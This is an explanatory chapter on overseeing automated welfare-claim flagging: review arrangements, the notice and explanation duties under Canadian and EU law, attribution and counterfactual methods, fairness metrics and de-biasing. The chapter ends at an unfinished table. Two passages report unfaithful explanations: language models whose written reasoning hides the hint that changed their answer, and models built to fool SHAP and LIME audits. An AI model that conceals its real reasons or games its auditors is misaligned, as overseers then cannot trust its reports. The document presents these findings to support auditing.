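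The agency could ask a university statistician with experience of public benefits to do the review, pay the university, and allow two months. The contract should give the reviewer the model, a year of claims with names removed, and the right to interview officers without their manager. It should also say how the reviewer will choose which claims to read. A random sample of 400 claims would contain only about five flagged ones, because the model flags 500 of the year's 40,000. The reviewer would learn more by reading 200 flagged claims, to see how often and why the flags are wrong, and a separate sample of unflagged claims, to see what the model misses.

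One reviewer is reasonable scrutiny when the potential harm is a three-week delay. Suppose the agency later wants to use the same model to stop payments that people already receive, and a new assessment puts it at Level IV. A wrong flag could then cause someone to lose their home before an officer reads the file.

The agency then needs two independent reports. It might choose the statistician again, along with a specialist in disability benefits. If each writes only about their own field, the agency will have no second opinion on either subject. Both should answer the most important questions, including whether the level is right and how often the model would stop a valid payment, without seeing each other's drafts. A newcomer would be safer than the statistician, who has already approved the model and may be reluctant to find a fault that was there the first time.

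Since the Treasury Board already has to approve a Level IV system, it could choose one of the two reviewers. The rules could also require an independent audit six months after launch and every year after that, because neither reviewer can see how officers behave once they have a backlog. If the reviewers disagree, the agency should send both reports to the Treasury Board unedited, since ministers who read a merged version might not realise there was a disagreement.

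## Notice and explanation

An outside reviewer of the flagging model reads a few hundred files. Claimants know their own files far better than any reviewer does, and can tell whether the earnings in them are right. But they can correct a mistake only if the agency tells them that it uses software (notice) and what the software relied on (explanation).

### What Canada requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (DADM) requires notice before a decision and an explanation after it. The duty to explain was vague until the directive was amended in 2023. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, from the review that led to the amendment, lists the lack of criteria for a "meaningful explanation" among the directive's problems.

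The 2023 schedule requires a general published explanation at Level I and an individual explanation for each refusal from Level II up. Above Level II, the notice gets longer but the explanation requirement doesn't change. Someone who loses their income at Level IV therefore gets the same kind of explanation as someone who is refused a minor permit at Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 proposal kept these steps but said more about what an explanation must contain. The published explanation would cover the system's role, the source of its data, its criteria, the meaning of its output and the results of any reviews or audits. The individual explanation would give the reason for the decision, the main factors behind the output, and how officers used that output. The last item matters for the flagging model because a refusal could result from an officer finding undeclared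 income or merely trusting the flag.

*Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) reports that the text adopted in June 2025 requires departments to tell people, through every service channel, that a system makes or assists the decision, and to explain how and why they decided. The notice clause closely follows the proposal, and both duties still vary with the impact level. Mabkhout criticises the directive for giving the people affected no concrete remedy. A claimant who gets a useless letter has to rely on general administrative law, as Mavis Baker did.

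The Dutch data protection authority makes a similar distinction in draft guidelines on automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations should always offer a general explanation unprompted, usually before the decision, for instance while someone fills in an application form. This timing would suit the benefits agency too, because some claimants will check their figures before submitting them if the agency states on the form that a program will compare declared earnings with employers' records.

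Publishing a description somewhere on a government website achieves much less. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the Canadian immigration department's published assessment and peer review of its visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasize transparency and procedural safeguards, but the applicants mostly worked out how decisions were made by comparing their cases with those of strangers. Reddit users aren't representative of all applicants, and the study can't show that a better document would have helped them. But it also found that waiting and uncertainty did harm that the assessment hardly captured. The same kind of harm is the main one in the benefits example.

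### Three meanings of "explainability"

People use "explainability" for three different tasks, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

| Task | Who needs it | Suitable methods | For the flagging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | The public and future claimants | A plain-language summary, or the rules themselves if they are simple | Which records the model compares, and what happens after a flag |
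| Giving reasons for one decision | The claimant, the officer, a court | Feature attributions, counterfactual statements | Which facts led to this flag |
| Showing engineers how the model works | Developers and auditors | Charts of how the score changes with one input, attributions averaged over many claims, tests of a neural network's internal parts | Whether the model treats a missing phone number as suspicious |

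A scorecard can do all three jobs. It adds fixed points for each fact, say 40 for earnings that don't match and 15 for a recent change of bank account, and flags any claim whose total is above a threshold. The agency can publish the card, a claimant can add up their own points, and an engineer can see the whole model on one page. More complex models need a separate method for each job.

A feature attribution divides a model's score among the facts that produced it. One common version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the flagging model gives each claim a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with an average of 20, and flags claims above 70. One claimant scores 74, and only two facts in her file are unusual: her declared earnings don't match her employer's record, and she recently changed her bank account.

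1. The software hides both facts. To hide a fact, it replaces the real value with values from other claimants' files and averages the resulting scores. With both hidden, the score is 20.
2. It reveals the earnings first, which raises the score to 50, and then the bank account, which raises it to 74. The earnings have added 30 points and the account 24.
3. It repeats this in the other order. The account now raises the score from 20 to 30, and the earnings raise it from 30 to 74. This time the account has added 10 points and the earnings 44.
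4. It averages the two results for each fact, which gives 37 points for the earnings and 17 for the account. Together they make up the 54 points between the average score and hers.

With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software uses a sample or a mathematical shortcut. The result also depends on the comparison group: if the software compared her only with other claimants who have part-time jobs, the earnings might account for fewer points. Replacing one fact at a time can also produce combinations that no real claimant would have, such as no job and a monthly wage.

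A claimant can do little with a score of 37. A counterfactual statement is more useful because it shows what would have changed the result. To produce one, the agency changes one fact and runs the model again. It can then tell the claimant that if the earnings had matched, the score would have been about 30 and the model would not have flagged the claim. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly because an organisation can give it without revealing the whole model.

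A decision usually has more than one true counterfactual. The claimant would have scored about 50 with her old bank account, which is also below the threshold. An agency that reports only one counterfactual can choose the one that embarrasses it least, so a rule-maker should require it to report the factor with the largest effect and any other factor that would have changed the result by itself.

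### A poor letter and a good one

The agency could send the claimant this letter:

> Our automated risk assessment system, which considers a range of factors, has selected your claim for additional verification. This helps us protect public funds. We will contact you if we need more information.

Every sentence in it is true, and she can't do anything with it. She doesn't know what the agency doubts, how long she will wait or whom to call, and "risk" suggests that someone suspects her of fraud. A better letter is longer:

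> We received your disability claim on 3 March. An officer needs to check it before we pay it. A computer program picked out your claim for this check, and about four in five of the claims it picks out turn out to be valid. The main reason was your earnings for January. You told us $640, but your employer's record shows $1,640. The program also took into account that you changed your bank account in February. It would not have picked out your claim if the earnings figures had matched, or if you had not changed your bank account. An officer, not the program, will decide by 24 March whether you get paid. If either earnings figure is wrong, you can send us your January payslip or call us on the number below. If you can't pay for rent or medicine while you wait, we will deal with your claim first if you tell us. You can also ask for a manager to review the delay.

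The claimant may see at once that her employer typed an extra digit. The letter also reveals something about how the model works, which could help a few people cheat. The agency can reduce this risk by leaving the exact threshold out of the letter and checking a small random sample of unflagged claims.

If the officer later refuses the claim, the agency owes the claimant a different explanation, one that gives the legal ground for the refusal. Earnings above the statutory limit may be a legal ground for refusing a disability benefit, but a score of 74 is not. An officer who relies on earnings has to state the limit and the evidence that the claimant exceeded it.

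### The legal floor in the EU

People in the EU can enforce some rights to an explanation themselves. For example, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an earlier ruling had found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her meaningful information or even to justify why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling did not know what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

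In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. Handing over an algorithm does not meet the requirement. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a detailed account of every step does not meet it either, because it would not be concise and intelligible enough. The better of the two letters comes close to this standard.

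A company can't withhold all information about its model by calling it a trade secret. Crowell & Moring's *Europe's Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision-Making Procedures and Principles* (2025) explains that the company may have to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. An agency that buys a flagging model should therefore make sure its contract lets it disclose the factors behind a flag.

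This GDPR right applies to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the model's flag stops the payment before any officer has looked at the file, a claimant could likewise argue that the delay is an automated decision, though the agency could object that an officer decides each claim.

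Article 86 of the AI Act is better suited to decisions in which a person has the final say. It lets people ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) to explain a decision about them that it based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, as Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) notes. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

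Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Since the high-risk rules for Annex III uses now start in December 2027, an agency could argue that it owes no explanation until then. But the GDPR already applies. Clyde & Co report that Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in a case about automated refusals of credit card applications.

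### Do explanations help people find errors?

Most experiments on this question have had disappointing results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model with only two inputs and the weight of each, while others saw more inputs or no weights. Those with the simple, visible model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

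Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This gives the benefits agency a reason to name the employer's record and the month instead of writing a fluent paragraph about risk.

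Letting people question a system in conversation doesn't stop them from relying on it too much either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He and colleagues (2025) gave about 300 people a loan approval task. Some could question the system through a chat interface, while others had a dashboard. The chat users felt they understood the system better, and they trusted it more. Both groups followed its wrong advice too often, and adding a large language model to the chat made this worse.

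These participants judged other people's cases or questions in which they had no personal stake. In *Questioning the Ability of Feature-Based Explanations to Empower Non-Experts*, Astrid Bertrand and colleagues (2023) studied customers' own choices. French law requires online sellers of life insurance to explain why a product suits the customer. In a simulated sale, explanations based on the customer's characteristics did not improve people's understanding or help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Wordier explanations made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment.

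In a study of 267 people by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), explanations of a loan decision made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Feeling better informed has some value, but an agency could produce the same feeling with a pleasant letter that conceals a mistake.

None of these studies followed real claimants to see whether they corrected a record or won an appeal. Results might be better for claimants, because a claimant knows what she earned in January, whereas a stranger can't know whether a model has valued an apartment correctly. The benefits agency, which flags 500 claims a year, could test this cheaply by randomly sending half of those claimants the short letter and half the long one, then counting how many records each group corrects and how long they wait. With 250 people in each group, it would have a good chance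 of detecting a rise in corrections from 10% to 20%, but could easily miss a small improvement.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Even a clear, specific explanation can be false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) tested two popular attribution tools, the second of which uses Shapley values. Both tools run a model on altered copies of real cases, which often look odd. The researchers built models that could detect these copies. The models discriminated on real cases, for example by race, but used a harmless feature on the altered copies, and the tools often reported that feature as the most important. An honest supplier wouldn't do this, but the result is a good reason for an auditor to test the model and not only its explanations.

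A language model's explanation of its answer can be misleading even when nobody intends it to be. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, they almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

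Models trained to reason at length before they answer have a similar problem. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, but an agency can test newer ones in the same way by adding an irrelevant detail to a set of claims and, where it changes the result, checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

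So the benefits agency shouldn't ask a language model why the flagging model picked out a claim, because the answer would be a well-written guess. It can reasonably use one to turn the calculated factors and the officer's notes into a letter in plain English, provided someone checks the letter against the file before it goes out.

People also give reasons that differ from their real ones. An officer who followed the flag without much thought may write "inconsistent earnings" because that is the reason shown on the screen.

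### Should a high level rule out opaque models?

No impact level in Canada's scheme prohibits models that nobody can explain. The Government of Canada includes an algorithm's ability to explain its outputs in the risk questions and gives mitigation credit for reasons that the system produces. But the whole algorithm area is worth at most 15 of 169 points, so a model can be completely opaque without reaching a high level.

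In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that agencies should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of opaque models with separate explanations. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the agency could use the explanation as the model. For records with meaningful columns, such as age or income, she finds simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, using little more than age and criminal history, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

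The philosopher Alex John London (2019) disagrees, at least for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. If an opaque model finds more tumours in careful trials, rejecting it because it can't be explained would lead to more deaths.

London's argument is strong for a scan but weaker for a benefits claim. A patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, while a claimant who loses money is entitled to a lawful reason that she can dispute. The agency could reply that its model only selects which claims to check, and that any refusal will rest on what the officer finds. That is a fair answer for refusals, but the flag is the only reason for the three-week wait. In the EU, when a decision is solely automated, the Court of Justice also requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and an approximation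 of an opaque model may not describe them.

From Level III up, a presumption against opaque models therefore seems right, but a complete ban would go too far. The agency would have to build the best scorecard it can and compare it with the opaque model on the agency's own claims. Suppose the scorecard finds the same 100 overpayments but wrongly flags 420 people instead of 400. Twenty more people would wait, but everyone flagged could get an exact reason and check it. Many officials would reasonably choose the scorecard. If the scorecard wrongly flagged 800 people, the opaque model would be better for claimants. The agency should then have to publish the comparison and pay flagged claims on time while it checks them.

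## Testing with metrics and reducing bias

The comparison between a scorecard and an opaque model rested on how many claimants each would wrongly flag. That count doesn't show who those claimants are, and a model with few errors can still make most of them in one group. To find out, the agency has to compare groups, in this order:

1. Choose the harm to measure.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Choose the metric that captures the harm.
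4. Set a limit, meaning the largest gap between groups that the agency will accept.
5. Work out how many claims the test needs and draw the sample.
6. Run the test.
7. If the gap is over the limit, correct the model and test it again on fresh claims.

The agency should write down its first five answers before it sees any results, because a team that picks its metric afterwards can usually find one that the system passes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat leaves these choices, including the metric and the limit, to departments. It asks them to describe the metrics they used and to say whether any differences they found between groups are justified.

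The flagging model does harm when it wrongly delays a claim, so its most serious error is flagging a valid one. For a model that picked claimants for extra help, the worse error would be overlooking someone who needed it.

The groups should come from the impact assessment. Suppose it identified a risk to people whose condition comes and goes, such as those with multiple sclerosis or bipolar disorder. They work in some months and not in others, and the model may treat their changing earnings as suspicious. These claimants are Group B, and everyone else is Group A.

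### What the metrics measure

The agency is testing a new version of the model that flags about 5,000 claims a year instead of 500. Officers have established which claims are valid, and the invented results are below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid claims | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| Valid claims that the model flags | 1,350 | 900 |
| Invalid claims | 3,000 | 1,000 |
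| Invalid claims that the model flags | 2,100 | 700 |

Four common metrics can be calculated from these counts. The selection rate normally measures how often people get the favourable outcome, which here means not being flagged.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | claims not flagged ÷ all claims | 88.5% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | valid claims flagged ÷ all valid claims | 5% | 10% |
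| Detection rate (or true-positive rate) | invalid claims flagged ÷ all invalid claims | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | invalid claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged | 60.9% | 43.8% |

The suspicion score behind the flag is calibrated between groups if claims with the same score are equally likely to be invalid in each group. In symbols, P(invalid | score = s, Group A) = P(invalid | score = s, Group B) for every score s. For example, if 60% of the Group A claims that score 74 are invalid, then 60% of the Group B claims that score 74 should be invalid too.

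The model detects invalid claims equally well in both groups, but people with valid claims are twice as likely to face a wrongful delay in Group B as in Group A. If Group B had Group A's false-positive rate, 450 fewer people a year would have their payments wrongly delayed.

### Why the four-fifths rule misses the problem

The best-known limit for such comparisons is the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 0.8 that US regulators use in employment. For the flagging model, Group B's selection rate divided by Group A's is 84 ÷ 88.5, or 0.95, so the agency could report that its model had passed.

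If the agency counted flags instead, the rates would be 11.5% and 16%, and their ratio would be 0.72. The same results pass or fail depending on which outcome the agency counts. The rule poorly suits a system that flags only a minority of people, because the shares of people not flagged are both high, and two high percentages nearly always have a ratio close to 1. A model that flagged 10% of one group and 25% of the other would still pass, with a ratio of 0.83.

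Even in employment, the ratio isn't conclusive. Under the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), federal agencies may look at a longer period or at similar uses elsewhere if the numbers are too small to be reliable. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", but machine-learning papers often treat it as the legal test. EU law has no equivalent number. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) found that European courts rarely define a significant disparity as a percentage, and instead decide case by case.

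### How many claims the test needs

A small sample can easily miss a real gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an auditor needs. For a comparison of false-positive rates with equal samples of valid claims, it comes to

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

where a and b are the two false-positive rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the result is about 430 valid claims per group.

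The number of valid claims needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. The agency needs about 2,200 per group to tell 5% from 7%, and about 8,200 to tell 5% from 6%. Group B has only 9,000 valid claims a year. For a rare condition with 180 valid claims a year, the agency would need more than two years to collect even 430.

The agency should therefore sample each group separately. About one claim in ten is invalid, so the agency needs about 480 claims from each group, or 960 in all. Only a quarter of claims come from Group B, so a simple random sample would need about 1,920 claims to include enough from that group.

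Officers then must check all 960 claims, including those the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody knows which are valid. They should not see the flags while checking, since these might influence their judgement. At four hours a claim and $60 an hour, the test costs about $230,000, which is a good reason to require it only at higher impact levels. Testing costs less after launch, because officers check every flagged claim anyway and the agency only has to pay for checking a sample of the others.

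The result should include a margin of error. If 43 of 430 valid claimants in Group B were flagged, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If the agency had found only 30 valid claims and the model had flagged three, the rate would again be 10%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a group in its error rates only if it has at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases.

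That work also found that borderline verdicts can change with a model's numerical settings. It ran the same models under different settings and checked whether the gap between groups stayed within five points. Six of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included that limit changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did. An agency whose margin of error includes the limit should collect more claims before announcing a pass or fail.

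### Why the metrics can't all be equal

In the worked example, the share of claims that are invalid, called the base rate, is 10% in both groups. Because the base rates are equal, a better model could in principle have the same false-positive rate, detection rate and precision for both groups. An imperfect model cannot do this when base rates differ.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation. Here p is the base rate:

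false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate

Suppose that 20% of Group B's claims were invalid, and that the model had the same precision (60.9%) and detection rate (70%) for both groups. The ratio of invalid to valid claims, p ÷ (1 − p), is 0.11 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, so the false-positive rate has to be 5% for Group A and 11.25% for Group B. The agency could lower Group B's rate to 5% while keeping the detection rate at 70%, but precision would then be 78% for Group B and 61% for Group A, giving an officer reason to take a flag on a Group B claim more seriously.

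Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions, which are that scores are calibrated as probabilities in each group, that valid claims have the same average score in both groups, and that invalid claims do too. (They wrote about people in general, but claims work the same way.) Let x be the average score for valid claims and y the average for invalid ones. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, and therefore x = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, this can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the model is never wrong. They also showed that the three conditions cannot all nearly hold unless the base rates are nearly equal or the model is nearly perfect.

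This caused the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts rearrest. The newsroom ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be correct because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data Chouldechova used.

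Amsterdam faced the same conflict with Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's results. The first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of Dutch ones. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a non-Dutch applicant. The first comparison suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the second suggests bias against Dutch applicants.

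The choice of metric should depend on the harm. An honest claimant cares about the chance of a wrongful delay, so the false-positive rate is the natural metric for the benefits agency. Precision matters more to the officers, who waste time on wrong flags. Amsterdam chose a third measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. Equalizing this share across groups spreads the burden evenly between them, but the measure can understate the risk to honest applicants in a group where many applications have problems.

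Before accepting a trade-off, the agency should also check a random sample of claims from both groups to see whether the groups' base rates really differ, since its records may only reflect whom officers suspected in the past.

### Correcting the model

The agency should first find out why the model flags so many valid claims in Group B. If the cause is that the model flags any change in earnings, the model could instead compare each month's declared earnings with the employer's record for the same month. That might remove most of the gap without any special technique. Deleting the diagnosis from the data would probably achieve little, because the pattern of earnings reveals much the same information.

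If the gap remains, there are de-biasing methods for each stage of training.

Reweighting changes the data before training. Suppose the agency trains its model on 1,000 past investigations, which found invalid claims in 240 of 600 cases in Group A (40%) and 240 of 400 in Group B (60%). Overall, 48% of the claims were invalid. If group and outcome were unrelated, Group B would have 48% of 400, or 192, invalid claims, so each of its 240 invalid claims gets a weight of 192 ÷ 240, or 0.8. Its 160 valid claims each get a weight of 1.3. In Group A, invalid claims get 1.2 and valid ones 0.87. The model then learns from weighted data in which 48% of claims in both groups are invalid. This is sensible if the original difference came from officers' suspicions, but it distorts the data if the difference was real.

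Adversarial de-biasing trains the scoring model alongside a second model, the adversary, which predicts from the suspicion score whether a claimant belongs to Group B. Training rewards the scoring model for finding invalid claims and penalises it when the adversary predicts accurately. The scoring model therefore learns to produce scores that reveal less about the group.

The simplest correction after training is to change the threshold above which the model flags a claim. Suppose the agency raises it for Group B only, until the false-positive rate is 5%. In this invented case, the detection rate also falls, from 70% to 56%.

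| Group B | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims flagged | 900 | 450 | 450 errors avoided |
| Invalid claims missed | 300 | 440 | 140 errors added |
| All claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,010 | 590 fewer checks |

If each missed claim costs $3,000, the agency loses $420,000. It saves about $142,000 in officers' time, so the net cost is about $278,000, or roughly $620 for each person who no longer waits for weeks. Many people would think that a fair price for a public body to pay. The false-positive rates are now equal, but the detection rates are 70% and 56%. The new threshold has not made the model any better at telling valid claims from invalid ones in Group B, which would require better data or a better model.

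### Where separate thresholds may be unlawful

Applying a different threshold to each group treats people differently because of their group, which discrimination law often restricts. In the EU, *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares such thresholds to quotas. The Court of Justice has held that selection must be based primarily on merit and that preference for a group may only break a tie, so the paper concludes that separate thresholds are unlikely to be lawful. Software also applies thresholds automatically, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) cites two of the Court's rulings, *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, which allowed flexible quotas but not automatic ones.

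The timing of a correction can also affect whether it is lawful. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that changes made before or during training are easier to justify under EU law than changes to the finished ranking. It adds that US law forbids employers from adjusting individual test results by race. It seems odd that reweighting could be lawful when a threshold with the same effect is not, especially as the threshold is easier to see and check.

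These rules come from employment, where candidates compete for the same job. Benefits are different, because nobody in Group A waits longer when the agency stops flagging valid claims in Group B. Disability may also differ from race or sex. For example, Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms expressly allows programmes that aim to improve the conditions of people disadvantaged by a disability. A Canadian agency may therefore have more freedom than a European employer, but it should ask its lawyers before it builds separate thresholds into the model.

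A single higher threshold for everyone avoids the legal question. Suppose it lowers the false-positive rate to 2.5% in Group A and 5% in Group B, and the detection rates to 60% and 56%. Then 1,125 fewer people wait, and the agency misses 440 more invalid claims. This reduces the harm, but the inequality remains because Group B's false-positive rate is still twice Group A's.

The agency must not close the gap by raising Group A's false-positive rate. Wrongly flagging another 1,350 people in Group A would make the rates equal, but nobody would be better off. When an employer or a state has tried to achieve equality by taking a benefit away from the better-treated group, the Court of Justice has used that group's treatment as the standard for both.

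### Does de-biasing work?

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios and significantly reduced accuracy or a similar measure in 53%. In 25% they made both worse, and no method was best in every scenario.

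More recent studies use newer methods but still find that results depend heavily on the data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional methods on six tasks. For predicting income, adversarial de-biasing cut the gap in selection rates between men and women from 18 percentage points to 5 but widened the gap in true-positive rates from 10 points to 22. For predicting reoffending, it widened the gap in selection rates between the sexes from 28 points to 35. On the same task, a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to equalise error rates cut the gap in selection rates between races from 29 points to 2, while accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.5%.

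For image models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly found that no bias-mitigation method was best on every dataset, and that a well-tuned ordinary model often did as well as the specialised ones. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, a routine technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

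Reducing bias can also make outcomes worse for the group that wasn't disadvantaged. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods to tabular data like the agency's. The selection rate rose for the disadvantaged group in 64% of 256 combinations of method and task with one sensitive attribute, and fell for the other group in 52%. When they applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group, that group gained and the other lost nothing. The overall selection rate was on average one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. The benefits agency could do the same, because it doesn't have to flag a fixed number of claims. But treating only one group's claims this way raises the same legal question as a separate threshold.

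Amsterdam's experience is the most relevant to a benefits agency, and it went badly. The first version of Smart Check was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, the difference almost disappeared in testing. The city reported in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

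The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications with problems. The city shelved it that November.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the past cases in the training data were marked as worth investigating, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model was trained on an unusual population. The three-month pilot also produced small numbers for each group, so chance may account for some of the change. Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

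It is mathematically possible to reduce bias on several definitions at once, though not to achieve equality on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. The first Smart Check was so poor that it might well have had room to improve on several. The case still shows why the second test has to use fresh claims and should cover groups that the correction was not meant to help.

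### Language models

An agency that buys a language model to summarise claimants' letters usually can't reweight the model's training data. But the agency can tell the model in the prompt to avoid bias, train it further or, if it has access, edit its internal calculations.

Prompts appear to reduce bias very well in simple tests. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting and four training methods on seven models. In one question, a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to say who is productive. Telling GPT-4o mini to reason step by step and avoid bias raised its share of unbiased answers to such questions from 47% to 92%. The training methods did much worse on average.

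Anti-bias prompts are less reliable when the task resembles real work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants. Prompts that worked in a simple test failed once the researchers added details such as a company's name and its description of its culture, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs, even when explicitly told to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompt that worked consistently across models.

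The difference is probably that the wheelchair question openly invites a stereotype, which a model can recognise and refuse, whereas a name on a CV does not. Karvonen and Marks got better results by finding and neutralising the patterns inside the model that correspond to race and gender, which reduced bias in every setting they tried. This requires access to the model's internals, so a buyer would have to ask the supplier to do it.

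Correcting one bias can also worsen another, as it did in Amsterdam. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four mitigation methods to ten small language models, targeting one kind of bias at a time, such as gender bias. Other kinds, such as religious bias, often got worse, and some models became less coherent.

The agency also should not replace its statistical model with a language model in the hope of fairer flags. Li and colleagues compared conventional methods of reducing bias with eight that choose which examples to put in a language model's prompt. The conventional methods left a 48% smaller gap in selection rates on average and were more accurate. Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, which is now old, but the conclusion held on the income data with GPT-5 and three other more capable models.

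Li and colleagues also found that earlier studies had been so positive about language models because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. With a realistic mix, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. A supplier's fairness figures are therefore of little use to an agency unless the test population resembles the agency's claimants.

### What should tighten with the impact level

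A rule-maker could turn these choices into a schedule. The numbers below are suggested for the benefits agency, and the sample sizes assume a 5% false-positive rate in the better-treated group.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
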